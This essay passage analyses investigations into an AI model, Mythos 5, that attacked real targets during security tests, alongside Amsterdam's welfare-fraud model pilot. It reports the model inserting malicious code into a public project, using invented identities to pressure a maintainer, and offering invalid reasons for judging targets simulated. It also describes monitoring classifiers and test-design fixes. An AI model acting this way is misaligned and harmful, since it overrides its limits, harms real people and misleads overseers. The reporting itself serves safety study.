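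The best lead is a set of training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and one without, and released the one without, which employees found much more usable. Later it went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued with a wider set of the exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 5.2 at that checkpoint to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The exercises reduced biased reasoning, but the experiment doesn't explain where the bias came from.

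### What Anthropic changed

Many of the practical changes came before the full assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

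Outside testers must now check that an environment is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. Prompts must state which targets are permitted and phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, and a model can use that as evidence that it is in a simulation, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Phrasing limits as instructions fits the results for Opus 4.7, which stopped when the operator prohibited access. Anthropic has since added impossible exercises of this kind to its pre-release tests.

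METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's independence matters because Anthropic has a commercial interest in how its models appear, and its July explanation was the more flattering one.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how general network monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the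 code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from Mythos 5. Because the actions clustered, the share of runs affected is the fairer measure. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). AISI had also scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

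In October, AISI (2026) published its analysis of why the model had acted this way, and Anthropic analysed the same incident separately. AISI's researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model never made the opposite mistake of wrongly concluding that a target was real. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in both directions.

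Both organisations found that evidence of a real target did little to deter Mythos 5, but their results differed on explicit warnings. When AISI edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's reruns, an explicit warning ended the original attack. Placement may be one reason for the difference, because Anthropic put its warning in the latest result the model had received, while AISI's was part of a longer summary. The scenarios also differed, and neither result shows that a warning will work in general.

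The two investigations also give different impressions of how unusual Mythos 5 is. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues tried various simulated situations and found similar problems in models from several companies, most prominently in Mythos 5. AISI's result is the better guide for anyone choosing a model on safety grounds, because a replay from a single point can't rule out that the other models would attack in different circumstances.

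Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Anthropic is more cautious about its own replications. AISI's advice seems safer, because Mythos 5 has also written that it was in a simulation when it was not.

### Amsterdam's pilot

Smart Check posed none of these interpretation problems, because officials could read its formula and correct a wrong entry. But even a full explanation of how it calculated a score could not show whether an investigation would find anything or whether the model treated groups fairly.

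The city tested the model for bias before anyone's benefits were at stake. This trial served much of the purpose of an impact assessment because it revealed the bias against people without Dutch citizenship. Reweighting the training examples removed much of that bias. But reweighting fits a model to a chosen set of past cases and doesn't guarantee the same result for new applicants, which is why the bias could reverse in the live pilot.

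In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, but interpreting that figure requires a base rate and a sample size. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 8,000 of each, it would be 4.4 standard errors. A small pilot can therefore show that a correction has not clearly worked, even if it cannot establish the size of the new bias.

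An unchanged success rate in investigations could also hide a small improvement, but nobody can tell without a comparison group. In an invented example, caseworkers used to investigate 70 of every 1,000 applicants and found a problem in 40 per cent of cases. If the model sends them 100 and the share stays at 40 per cent, they find 12 more problems and investigate 18 more people without finding one. If caseworkers had picked the extra 30 cases themselves, they might have found fewer problems, because they would already have investigated the most suspicious applicants.

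Amsterdam stopped anyway, and it was right to, because the model was meant to find problems more accurately and more fairly and the city had no evidence that it did either. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation in 2025, after the city had stopped, so their reporting explained the decision to the public but did not cause it.

### Which findings led to action

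| Tool | What it contributed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of Claude transcripts | The four incidents | One incident, until the search widened |
| Claude's reasoning and answers | The grounds the models gave | The bias in those grounds |
| Reruns of Claude | Which warnings and instructions stopped an attack | Where the bias came from |
| Activation tools | Hints of unwritten doubt | Any conclusion that stood on its own |
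| Smart Check's readable formula | The reason for every flag | Whether the flag was right |
| Smart Check's trial before launch | Bias against people without citizenship | The reversal in live use |
| Smart Check's live pilot | Unequal errors and no clear gain | What caseworkers would have done |

The Amsterdam project ended because of the pilot's measured outcomes, and the readable formula played little part in the decision. At Anthropic, discovering the incidents was enough to prompt the pause in testing and the new blocking classifier, nine days before the assessment appeared. The explanation had more influence on training. After identifying biased reasoning as a fault, Anthropic could measure it in older models, compare versions of Mythos 5 and find that the company had left out exercises that would probably have helped.
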